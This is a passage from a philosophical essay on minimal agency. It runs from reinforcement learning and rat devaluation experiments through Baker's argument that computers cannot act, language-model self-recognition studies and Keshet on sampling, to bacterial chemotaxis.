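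Skinner described the same effect in animals. A street that has often led to Central Park becomes rewarding in its own right. He called anything that becomes rewarding in this way a conditioned reinforcer. Researchers have also used the update beyond toy problems, to train programs that set prices.

However, a single number may be too simple to describe a purpose. Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such a number. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, report a proof that this holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that the agent can rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them, but people may be unable to compare a walk on the beach with a breakfast. Abel and colleagues also complain that their field has standard mathematical models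 of environments but none of agents. They call this preoccupation with environments "behaviourist", and Skinner too said much more about the animal's environment than about the animal.

### The image classifier and the Atari player

Researchers routinely describe programs trained by reinforcement learning as agents, but rarely describe programs that label pictures that way. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that this usage is right. He is concerned with minimal agency, which separates the simplest agents from things that are not agents and does not require plans, emotions or reflection.

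He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom action is behaviour governed by thought. On Dretske's account, an output of a system is an action if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has internal states that are correlated with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in one of those states.
3. It learns this partly because the states are correlated with that feature.

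When a bird learns to eat red pellets, a state of its visual system that occurs when the pellets are in front of it comes to trigger pecking, because the bird finds them palatable. This link formed because the state occurred when red pellets were present, so Dretske holds that the state has come to represent them, and that the bird pecks because it "thinks" that red pellets are there. Requiring that the link be learned excludes the thermostat, whose makers connected its states to its outputs. Dennett asked why learning should matter so much more than design or evolution, and Butlin grants Dretske the point without fully defending it.

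Butlin objects that the three conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it receives an image and assigns a probability to each category. An algorithm then uses the correct label to adjust the network's connections so that the correct answer becomes more likely. Eventually, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the answer "panda". Training has made the pattern cause this answer because the pattern correlates with pandas, so AlexNet meets all three conditions. But it pursues no goal, and few people would call it an agent. It has a function, but so does a heart, which isn't an agent.

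DQN, a system from 2015, learned to play Atari video games at a human level by combining a neural network with Q-learning. It receives the pixels on the screen and changes in the score, and chooses joystick moves. Butlin points to two differences from AlexNet: DQN is not told which move would have been correct, and its moves affect the input it receives next. To score well, DQN has to learn moves that gain nothing immediately but lead to situations where it can gain a lot, like pressing the lever in the example above.

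Butlin therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, through a process sensitive to those outputs' instrumental value. In such a process, information about how outputs change later inputs influences the learning, and the learning serves to increase some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of exchanges with the environment.

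This account has some unexpected consequences. A program that plans a perfect route using a map from its programmers is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent either, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next. A person who did the same would obviously be acting, though Butlin could reply that people are agents because of everything else they have learned.

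For Butlin, history also matters more than present behaviour. If engineers stop DQN's training and freeze it, it remains an agent, because past learning still explains its moves. If they then record which move it makes on each screen and train a second network to give the same answers, in the way AlexNet was trained, the second network plays equally well but is not an agent. This contradicts Poole and Mackworth, who judge an agent solely by how it acts. Butlin's reason is that the second network's training was never sensitive to later effects. Those effects influenced it only through the recorded moves it copied.

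The distinction between the two networks is attractive, but copying files makes it awkward to maintain. If engineers load DQN's connections onto a new computer, that machine has never played a game, yet it would be strange to say that it is not an agent. But if a history can reach the new machine through a file, it is less clear why it cannot reach the second network through a record of moves. Butlin can answer that the file preserves what the learning produced, while the record preserves only its effects. It is doubtful that agency should depend on this difference, at least for anyone who wants to know what the machine will do.

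### Looking ahead

DQN chooses actions by comparing their values, without predicting their results. Other programs learn a model of their environment and use it to look ahead. Butlin describes one of these, R-Max, which keeps two tables. One lists the state to expect after each action in each state, and the other lists the reward to expect in each state. To choose an action, R-Max evaluates every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first step of the best one.

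In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which search ahead with a model can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. A simulated rat that looks ahead presses the lever because its model predicts a pellet and it assigns the pellet a high value. This resembles the standard account of action, with the prediction in the role of Davidson's belief and the value in the role of the desire.

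Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, makes the same comparison but doubts that a theory of such choices is a theory of agency. In one box, the lever yields food and the chain yields water, each 70 per cent of the time. In another, both yield food 70 per cent of the time. For a rat that is equally hungry and thirsty, all four actions have the same value, but only the first box lets it get a drink when it has eaten enough. Liljeholm measures this control by how much the probabilities of the outcomes differ between the actions, which gives 0.7 bits for the first box and zero for the second. She objects that an action's value combines what the action does with how much the animal currently wants the result.

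This is a good objection to using the final values as a measure of agency. It is less damaging to Butlin's view, because a program like R-Max stores the effects of actions and the values of outcomes in separate tables and combines them only when it chooses an action. This separation lets it choose differently when the values of outcomes change.

Some philosophers think that any kind of agency requires a model. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. The program in the lever example would not count as an agent on this view because it only stores values, although Butlin counts it as a minimal agent.

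### The rats and the spoiled pellets

A rat pressing a lever looks the same whether it acts out of habit or because it wants the food pellet. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends both on the result the animal expects and on how much it wants that result. A simple way to test the second condition is to make the result less desirable and see whether the animal still works for it.

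Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind whether or not they pressed the lever. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food they had worked for and the other group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how this was done with sugar pellets, by pairing eating them with illness caused by an injection of lithium chloride.

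Afterwards the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Both groups had acquired an aversion to something, so illness in general cannot explain the difference. A further test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The absence of food in the test is essential. If pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that it now led to something nasty. Because it produced none, no rat had ever pressed the lever and got a pellet it disliked. To press less from the start, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings these pellets, and that these pellets are bad.

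The simulated rat shows why a store of values is not enough for this. After training, pressing has a value of 9 and grooming a value of 2. Suppose the rat then finds pellets in its cage, away from the lever, and eating them makes it ill. After several bouts of illness, the value of eating drops from 10 to −5. Leaving a pellet alone has a value of 0, so the rat now does that instead of eating it. But the value of pressing is still 9, because Q-learning changes it only when the rat presses.

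The rat therefore presses in the test. The tray stays empty, the error is 0 + 0 − 9 = −9, and the value of pressing falls by half to 4.5. A second press lowers it to 2.25 and a third to about 1.1, after which the rat prefers to groom. A control rat that became ill from some other food also starts at 9 and presses three times, so which food made the rat ill makes no difference to how often it presses.

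A rat that looks ahead calculates the value of pressing when it has to choose. Its model predicts that pressing will produce a pellet, which it would do better to leave than to eat. Pressing is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, less than the 2 for grooming, so the rat grooms and never presses. For the control rat that looks ahead, the pellet is still worth 10 and pressing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it presses. Like the rats that look ahead, the real rats differed between groups.

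Rats press in this goal-directed way early in training, but after long practice their pressing becomes less sensitive to what the food is worth. The reward schedule also affects whether pressing becomes a habit. If one press in ten is rewarded on average, pressing twice as fast brings twice as much food. If only one press a minute is rewarded, as in Skinner's Saturday experiment, pressing faster brings almost nothing extra, and rats are more likely to develop a habit.

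Even a rat that has a goal may fail the test because it has not yet found out that it no longer wants the food. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for sugar solution, with the order reversed for half the rats. They injected eight rats with lithium chloride, to make them ill, straight after a session with the solution, and another eight six hours later, too late to put them off it. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after their illness did perform the first action less. The action closest to the food seems to respond directly to the aversion, whereas the earlier one seems to depend on a value that the rat has to learn by tasting. People may also order a dish that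 once made them ill and discover only when they taste it that they no longer like it.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, accept that a failed test may mean only that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. But they insist that some results must count against an animal's having beliefs and desires, or people will end up ascribing them to sunflowers. Their example tests the first part of the definition, what the animal expects its action to bring about. A pigeon has learned that a small visual signal means food. The experimenters then make any peck at the signal cancel the food. The pigeon keeps pecking and gets nothing until the signal loses its attraction. Once the pecking stops, food follows the signal again, and the pigeon goes back to pecking. One bird went through two complete cycles in 40 trials.

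It is hard to argue that this pigeon pecks because it believes that pecking brings food, since its pecking returns just when not pecking has brought food. On this evidence, the peck, Skinner's favourite example of operant behaviour, can be less purposeful than it looks. Heyes and Dickinson add that evolution makes many automatic reactions look sensible in an animal's usual surroundings, so experimenters have to create unusual surroundings to find out whether the animal is acting on a belief.

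### What the test asks of behaviourists

A behaviourist can accept all of these tests, because the experimenters fed the rats, made some of them ill and counted presses without examining their brains. The tests also define "purpose" more precisely than Rosenblueth and colleagues did in 1943, because they distinguish a movement that merely ends at a goal from one that depends on the goal's value.

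This result is hard to explain with the simplest behaviourist theory, though. On that theory, food only strengthens a link between the box and the press, so spoiling the pellets later could make no difference until the rat had pressed for them again. Skinner could account for the result by including more of the rat's history and saying that the rate of pressing depends both on what pressing has produced and on what has followed eating the same food elsewhere. This rule predicts the result correctly without reference to anything inside the rat.

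But as with the turnstile, the rule leaves out differences that matter. A program that stores values could also pass the test if it remembered past presses and trained on them again during the night. With the value of a pellet now at 0, three rehearsals would lower the value of pressing from 9 to about 1.1, and in the morning the simulated rat would groom at once. DQN does store past moves and train on them repeatedly. So passing the test does not prove that a system looks ahead when it chooses. To distinguish planning from rehearsal, an experimenter could test the rat immediately after the illness, leaving no time for rehearsal, or give it very little time to decide, which should hinder a planner more. An experimenter would not think of either test without a theory about what goes on inside the rat.

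Behaviourists therefore have a test for acting with a purpose, in the psychologists' sense. They still need inner states to explain why an animal or program passes the test and to predict when it will fail. Chomsky was right that explanation requires inner states, but the evidence for the explanation can consist entirely of behaviour.

Programmers can sometimes inspect a program's inner states. For example, a programmer can find the entry for the pellet in R-Max's table of rewards, change it from 10 to −5 and watch the program stop pressing. But the programmer also chose the original 10, whereas nobody had to tell the rats that sugar is good and illness is bad.

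## The computer that says "I"

Neither of the tables that R-Max uses to look ahead needs an entry for R-Max itself. A person who intends to press a lever, however, thinks of the pressing as something that she herself will do. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, used this difference to argue that no machine is an agent:

1. To be an agent, something must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
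3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

On this view, machines cannot lie or make promises, because both require intentions. A program that won the imitation game by posing as a human would therefore not have lied.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Baker allowed that computers have thoughts, in the weak sense of internal states with a content such as "2 + 2 = 4", and denied only that they have the thoughts people express with "I". Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, notes that her title is stronger than her conclusion. To show that computers *can't* act, she needs the third premise to mean that no machine could ever have a first-person perspective.

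### The millionaire on the sheep farm

Baker took her account of intention from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. On his account, to intend to do something is to be disposed to think, and to endorse, a thought like "I shall do it", though not necessarily in words. Castañeda distinguished such thoughts from beliefs about oneself, including predictions. Intending to be on time for a lecture makes a man hurry, but predicting from his own habits that he will be late doesn't make him dawdle.

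The thought also has to be about himself as "I", and Baker used a story to explain why. Kidnappers seize J. Johnson, a New York multi-millionaire, hit him on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont. He remembers nothing and scrapes a living on a sheep farm, where he reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire J. Johnson. Later he wins the Vermont lottery and, at about the same time, reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed.

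| | Does he believe that J. Johnson is wealthy? | Does he believe that he himself is wealthy? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lottery | Yes | No |
| After the lottery | No | Yes |

He can have either belief without the other, so they are different beliefs, even though both are about the same man. Castañeda called the "he himself" in such reports a "quasi-indicator". It shows that the man would express the belief by saying "I". Baker called the first-person perspective irreducible because no name or description can replace "I" in such beliefs.

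John Perry argued in 1979 that the beliefs we express with "I" matter for action. In his example, which *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) retells, a shopper follows a trail of sugar through a supermarket. He believes that someone is making a mess, but he stops to check his own cart only when he realises, "I am making a mess."

### Why a computer's "I" might be only a name

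Any computer can print the word "I". Baker compared this to a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me". The word "me" refers to the poison, but the poison has no thoughts about itself.

She gave two main reasons for thinking that computers can do no better. One is that programs follow rules, and no rules lead from facts about a person to that person's beliefs about himself. Oedipus knew that somebody had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer. People draw conclusions like this in such varied conditions that Baker thought it futile to look for rules. They also draw them from first-person beliefs they already have, so this kind of reasoning cannot explain how anyone acquires the first of those beliefs.

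Her other reason is that people cannot be mistaken about whom they mean by "I". If Smith says, "I have heartburn," she may be having a mild heart attack, but she cannot be wrong about whose chest it is. Baker then imagined a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. Suppose that Q is overheating and R is not. When someone asks whether Q is overheating, Q correctly answers yes. But whenever the answer has to contain "I", Q answers as if it were R, and prints, "No, I am running cool." Baker concluded that when a computer uses "I", the word is just one more name for a computer. She saw no difference between a computer that scans itself and one that scans a unit that happens to be itself, just as there are not two ways for a refrigerator to defrost itself.

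She refused to say what evidence would show that a machine had a first-person perspective. She argued that any list of conditions would either use the idea of "he himself" and so be circular, or leave it out and fail to guarantee the perspective. She added that a Turing test would at best show that people can make mistakes.

### Dogs, infants and the first premise

Baker called her first premise a matter of definition. Poole and Mackworth define "agent" differently, so they could accept her whole argument as one about agents in the full sense.

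The definition also excludes most animals. Baker wrote that dogs and chimpanzees cannot entertain propositions and so cannot form the thoughts that full agency requires. The rats that pressed less for food they had come to dislike would not be agents either. Baker allowed that dogs do some things intentionally, because they can think without entertaining propositions. But her conclusion that machines cannot behave intentionally at all does not follow. If a dog can dig for a bone intentionally without thinking "I shall dig", a machine's inability to think this does not show that it does nothing intentionally.

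Small children posed a similar problem. Baker wanted to credit them with intentions even if they lack the concept of causality, so she did not require agents to believe that they have the power to bring about what they intend. She required only that they not regard it as already settled. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) describes the general difficulty that philosophers who start from human intentional action have in saying anything positive about simpler kinds of agency.

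According to Berkich, Baker later revised her view to distinguish a rudimentary first-person perspective, which infants and other animals have, from a robust one, which only persons have. A dog with the rudimentary kind needs no concept of itself. Baker gave the dog's reasoning as "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there." Here "there" means a place in relation to the dog, which is automatically at the centre of its own world. She counted such creatures as minimal agents. She also came to hold that artefacts are not inferior to natural objects merely because people made them.

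With these changes, a machine might qualify as a minimal agent. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, Berkich's main example, received their destinations from mission control but worked out their own routes by building maps and comparing the slopes and obstacles on possible paths. "Rock ahead, so go round it" has the same form as the dog's reasoning. A sceptic could reply that the dog presumably has experiences and the rover has none. In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse makes experience part of the lower of two levels of self-involvement, which a rover's map would not be enough to reach. But to use this reply, Baker would need to show that minimal agency requires experience, and her 1981 argument doesn't show that.

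### Acting without thinking "I"

The second premise depends on Castañeda's account of intention, which Berkich replaces with Davidson's. On Davidson's account, someone who waves to greet a friend needs only a belief and a desire that cause the wave in the right way, not the thought "I shall wave". Baker could answer that the person must still believe that *he himself* will greet the friend by waving. Berkich replies that a belief about the thing that is in fact oneself is enough. A robot could have such a belief by representing itself, without being self-conscious.

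He adds that a caveman who had to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it would lose seconds he needed to escape the sabre-toothed tiger. This is unfair to Castañeda, who treated intending as a disposition, not as a speech one makes to oneself. Perry's shopper is also a problem for Berkich. The shopper too has a belief about the person who is in fact himself, that this person is making a mess, and it does not make him stop. Something has to connect the belief to the believer's own movements, and the remaining issue is whether that connection has to be a thought.

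Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, argue that action does not require first-person thought. In their main example, François ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that he believes that François is about to be shot and that he is François, and so concludes, "I am about to be shot." They think a shorter explanation can be complete: he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks.

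Someone else in the room might have the same beliefs and the same wish, and yet not duck. Cappelen and Dever explain this with their Action Inventory Model, in which each agent has a stock of actions it can perform, and an intention leads to action only when it matches one of them. The intention "François ducks" matches an action that François can perform, but none that his neighbour can.

They also describe a robot called Robbie, which has a map of the world with its origin at the centre of the earth. Robbie appears on the map as one object among many, labelled "R". It also has target maps, which show how things should be. To put a book on a table, its program finds the book nearest to R, closes the gap between R and the book, and so on. Cappelen and Dever see no reason to deny that Robbie acts, although nothing in the robot stands for "I".

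Robbie doesn't even need to know which object on the map it is, they argue, because an action can depend on a fact that the agent doesn't represent. To catch a high ball, a baseball player has to run so that the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation changes at a constant rate, but he needs no beliefs about tangents. Robbie's wiring can likewise ensure that its own legs move when R has to move.

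The model does not fit people very well. Suppose that François has lost his memory, like J. Johnson. If he reads that François is about to be shot, he will probably look around for François instead of ducking. On the Action Inventory Model, he should duck, as long as "François ducks" is in his stock of actions. But Cappelen and Dever say they are describing how action could work, not how it works in people. One possible agent of this kind is enough to refute the second premise.

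Robbie could also make the mistake that Baker's Q makes. If an engineer moved the label "R" to another robot on the map, Robbie would move its legs to bring the other robot closer to the book. This would be a fault in the machine, but it would hardly show that Robbie had not acted when the label was right. Baker gives a good account of a mistake that people cannot make, but she does not explain why something that can make it cannot act.

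### Machines that recognise their own messages

The third premise would matter even if the second were false, because many people will think a being with no sense of itself is at most a minimal agent. Berkich objects that Baker's argument from rules treats every machine like a wind-up toy car that follows a route cut into the edge of a plastic disc. A real machine can use sensors to gather information that no programmer supplied, learn by trial and error, and run programs that other programs wrote.

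This reply is inadequate because information from a sensor may also be about "the thing at such a place" and never about "me". A better objection is that Baker's argument only concerns inference. She may be right that nobody reasons their way to a first-person perspective, but children acquire one, presumably as their brains develop. A machine could acquire one through training, also without inferring it.

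The argument from Q and R has a simpler weakness. It shows only that someone could build a computer that misuses "I". To support the third premise, Baker needs her more general claim that we can describe every state of every computer without using "he himself". Recent experiments on language models are relevant to this claim.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether models distinguish their own messages from those of others. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which labels show whether each message comes from the model (the "assistant"), the user, or the "system", which supplies general instructions. The experimenters put each of 150 neutral texts under all three labels, so any difference in how a model treated the same text had to come from the labels and their accompanying formatting. They then asked the model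 whether "you", the user or the system had written the message.

In 13 of the 25 models, the internal activity for the model's own message stood clearly apart from the activity for the other two. Seven of those 13 models also recognised their own messages when asked. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. None of the 12 models without the internal mark recognised its own messages. If the mark and the recognition were unrelated, the chance that all seven would fall among the 13 is

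C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 = 0.004,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of these models, testing one of them both with and without written reasoning. When they gave a model's own message the mark of a user's message, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less. When they gave a user's message the model's own mark, the models became more likely to claim it, though in some cases only slightly. After either edit, the models still answered a multiplication problem and a question about the message's content correctly at least 93 per cent of the time, so the edits had not simply confused them.

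In a further test, the model played a game in which a "setter" thinks of a number and a "guesser" tries to find it. One message announced that its writer was the setter, and the model had to respond without being asked who wrote it. The right move was to reply "Go ahead" if the message carried the model's own label, and to guess a number if it carried the user's. Five of the seven set-ups could play well enough to be tested. In all five, editing the mark changed the role the model took, and never in the wrong direction.

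The game resembles the story of the shopper. "The writer of this message is the setter" is a third-person description, like "the person making a mess", and the model acts on it as the setter only if it treats the message as its own. The easiest way to report this is to say that the model takes *itself* to be the setter. Baker thought that describing a computer would never require this kind of report.

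She could answer that the model takes *the assistant* to be the setter and continues the assistant's part, so that "assistant" is only a name. The design gives this answer some support, because Li and colleagues wrote the texts themselves, so the models "recognised" messages they had never produced. According to *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that models have little consistent ability to recognise their own outputs. The recognition can also depend on a formatting detail. Qwen3.8-27B's earlier messages normally include an empty block for reasoning. When the experimenters left it out, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10, although the model still claimed 63 per cent of its messages if it could reason before answering.

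A second experiment comes closer to J. Johnson's situation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) examined whether models associate their own names with good things and with "me". A model may know a great deal about GPT or Gemini without any indication that it is either one. The experimenters told some models their true identity and told others that they were a rival model. They report that this strongly affected the models' preferences. If so, we need to distinguish a model that favours GPT from a model that favours itself and believes that it is GPT, as we do with the man on the sheep farm. A sceptic can still say that the model has learned from human writing that speakers favour whatever they say they are.

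Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, gives evidence on the other side. She traced statements about the self through the training of two families of small models, using 66 saved stages and about 90,000 continuations. When she asked a finished model for its own diary, it described a typical human day. When she asked it to write as a fictional AI, it produced AI-like content in 12 of 25 entries. The model could therefore write as an AI but did not when asked for its own diary, so its "I" evidently did not refer to the machine. She also found that sentences in which a model denies being conscious were almost absent from the vast body of text used in early training, but common in the small set of sample dialogues used later. She concludes that trained denials are no better as evidence than trained claims to be conscious. Asking a model whether it has a first-person perspective therefore cannot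 settle the third premise.

Her largest model had 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while those of Li and colleagues had between 7 and 320 billion, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that some machines lack anything like a first-person perspective and that others have at least part of one. This counts against the third premise, which is about all machines. Baker could insist that a true first-person perspective requires consciousness, which none of these experiments tests. But she agreed to count any internal state with the right content as a thought, and said she meant "conceiving of one's thoughts as one's own" in an equally weak sense. By that standard, a state that marks a message as the model's own and determines which part the model plays in a game is a serious candidate for at least part of a first-person perspective.

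### Borrowed meaning

A follower of Searle will ask whether the mark means "mine" to the model, or only to the researchers who found it. Searle's argument that computers have no intentionality of their own rests on the Chinese room, the most influential thought experiment in the philosophy of AI according to *Agents and Philosophy*. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room, receives Chinese characters through a slot, and looks up in a rule book which characters to send back. Her answers make sense to Chinese readers outside, but she understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer understands no more than she does, since it too only handles symbols according to rules. Block had objected only to a machine that looks up every answer, but Searle's argument, if sound, applies to every program.

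The usual reply is that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese, much as a brain understands although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rules and still not understand Chinese. But nobody had disputed that the person doesn't understand it, and Searle's answer leaves open whether something else in the arrangement does.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Keshet uses a thermometer to distinguish the two kinds of intentionality. A thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a cold room is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. A person who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard is mistaken, because the thought means something to that person. Berkich points out that sceptics make the same distinction for agency. On their view,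 a robot's agency is borrowed from its designers, even when its behaviour surprises them.

Keshet uses the distinction to argue that language models cannot bear moral responsibility. On this view, responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does, and commitment requires original intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own, which language models lack. Keshet attributes a model's different answers to the same question to random sampling, though they may look like choices.

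At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The number T, or "temperature", controls how random the result is. Suppose a model has written "I will" and the only candidates for the next token are "keep", with a score of 2, and "break", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks "keep" 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 88 per cent, and at 2 it falls to 62 per cent. If the operator sets the program to always take the most likely token, it always picks "keep".

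Keshet is right that none of these settings turns the output into a commitment. A promise that depends on a random draw is a weak one, and lowering the temperature does not make it more sincere. But the scores might come from a computation that weighs reasons for and against keeping the promise, and if so, the draw at the end matters little. A shopper who has good reasons to buy apples and picks one of two equally good ones at random has still chosen to buy apples. An argument that the system does not choose therefore has to rest on how the scores are computed rather than on the sampling.

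Keshet says that the computation follows statistical patterns in human text and involves no self-reference. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' results, at least for the seven models that recognised their own messages. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the first phase, in which a model learns to predict existing text. But many models then go through reinforcement learning, which, as Šekrst describes, adjusts them to produce answers that score well. In that phase, models sample their own answers and learn from the results.

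Keshet's reply to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, also fails to address the theory. Keshet argues that matching inputs and outputs do not show that a system's states mean anything to it. A functionalist can agree, because functionalism is about the roles that states play inside the system.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that we can find out empirically whether an AI system has commitments, and that one with strong enough commitments can be accountable for what it does. The best evidence in the paper is a pattern of behaviour in which a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another produce an excuse for breaking them, without treating either as binding. Checking for this pattern is a reasonable test of commitment, but a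 machine could in principle pass it.

### Explanation and unity of purpose

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, starts from explanation instead of meaning. He holds that we should regard a system as an intentional agent if we have good explanatory reasons to do so. This is Dennett's method, but many people read Dennett as saying that being an intentional agent consists in being well explained as one, whereas List treats a good explanation of this kind as evidence of a real capacity. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move.

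List argues that a lower-level description of something does not make a higher-level one false. An engineer can describe a language model as multiplications, and a physiologist can describe a person as firing neurons. But nobody could explain why people vote as they do by listing their neurons. This answers the complaint, which Keshet also makes, that the intentional stance is only a convenient way of talking.

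He also requires that the higher-level states make a difference to what the system does. His intention to vote "yes" causes his arm to go up because he would not raise it without that intention, and with it he would raise his arm even if other details were slightly different. Programmers can test this in a machine more directly than psychologists can in people. When Li and colleagues edited the mark, the model's part in the game changed as predicted, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

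List excludes thermostats and chess computers because we can explain them at least as simply without mentioning choice. This is convincing for the thermostat. He suggests that a chess computer is just a device with a rule that leads from each position to the next. But the only short way to state that rule is that the computer picks the move that best serves its objective, and List admits in a footnote that this may reintroduce choice. His test therefore seems to include more machines than he would like.

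He does not require consciousness, so Baker would think he has left out the most important thing. He would reply that consciousness is separate from agency. This distinction is sensible, but it means his agents may have no point of view at all.

Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that agents also need mechanisms that keep their goals in a fairly stable balance. Ascribing goals on the basis of behaviour already requires the behaviour to be fairly coherent. But if goals are real representations inside a system, a machine could contain many that constantly defeat one another, even if it had a good method of pursuing each. Shea's example is a guest at a buffet who wants both to eat and to be well thought of. If he gorges himself one minute and starves himself to impress his friends the next, he will achieve neither goal.

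Shea treats such coherence as a matter of degree, and notes that people are often incoherent too. A system needs more of it as its ways of pursuing goals become more complex. On this view, a model that defends keeping promises in one conversation and excuses breaking them in another is less of an agent than it might be, but engineers could make it more coherent through design or training.

It is unclear, however, what has to be coherent. A guest at a buffet has one body and one evening to act in, while a language model may be holding thousands of conversations at once, none with access to the others. The mark that Li and colleagues found distinguishes speakers within a single conversation. If there is an agent there with purposes of its own, it may last only as long as the conversation.

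## The bacterium

Few people would say that a bacterium swimming towards sugar intends to get there. If it still acts, then acting requires less than Davidson or Baker thought, and a program might meet the lower standard. Several philosophers and biologists accept that the bacterium acts but resist the conclusion about programs, because they think even the simplest living thing has something that current software lacks.

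The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several thin filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell along in a fairly straight run of about a second. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart, and the cell tumbles briefly before setting off in a more or less random direction. The cell is too small for the sugar concentration to differ much between its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time. Its receptors keep a chemical record of the last few seconds, and while the concentration is rising, the next tumble tends to come later.

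Suppose the cell swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last on average 1.5 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it. One run each way brings the cell 30 − 20 = 10 micrometres closer in 2.5 seconds, so it approaches the sugar at about 4 micrometres per second, even though it picks its directions at random and needs no map. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) point out in *Defining Agency* that, for the bacterium, the environment is only a succession of stronger and weaker signals, and that it has no access to its own movements through space.

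### Burge's primitive agency

A current can carry a dead bacterium along the same path that a living one swims. Only the living one seems to do anything, and this difference does not depend on intentions. In a report, the John Templeton Foundation (2023) notes that most modern biologists nevertheless see no need to speak of agency in cells, and asks why people who recognise purposes in their own behaviour should rule them out in simpler organisms.

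The philosopher Tyler Burge (2009) thinks most accounts of action over-intellectualise it. In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, he describes a "primitive agency" that requires neither reasons nor mental representations. An organism acts in this sense when it behaves as a coordinated whole and the behaviour comes from its central capacities, not merely from one of its subsystems. A paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, eats by turning its body until its mouth faces the food. Burge counts this turning as an action of the whole cell, but he doesn't count the passage of proteins through its membrane as one. Shivering and sneezing involve the whole animal, but he considers them passive because they don't normally come from its central capacities.

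Burge also distinguishes perceiving a thing from merely registering information about it, according to a review of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A bacterium's receptors presumably only register sugar, but on his account the bacterium can still act.

"Central" is hard to define for a single cell. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, considers the nucleus as a candidate, but it regulates almost everything a cell does, including the processes that Burge wants to exclude. It also doesn't directly control swimming. In many algae, sensors and channels in the cell membrane do that. Animals raise a similar problem, since the brain controls sneezing and shivering as well as walking. A bacterium has no nucleus, and the few proteins that link its receptors to its motors look more like a subsystem than a centre.

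Pollon's own proposal does not require a centre. On this view, the most basic kind of action is moving oneself to the best overall position, given several possibly competing features of the environment. Bacteria seem to qualify, because attractive and harmful chemicals both affect how often they tumble. But Poole and Mackworth's coffee robot also has to balance a short route against the danger of the stairs. Pollon defines the best position by an organism's biological needs, so the robot would be excluded because it has no needs of its own.

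### Boundary, source and norms

Barandiaran and his co-authors tried to define what makes needs and goals a system's own. They reviewed definitions of "agent" from robotics, biology and AI, and found that they share the idea that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to goals or norms. From this they derived three conditions, which they consider jointly necessary and sufficient for agency.

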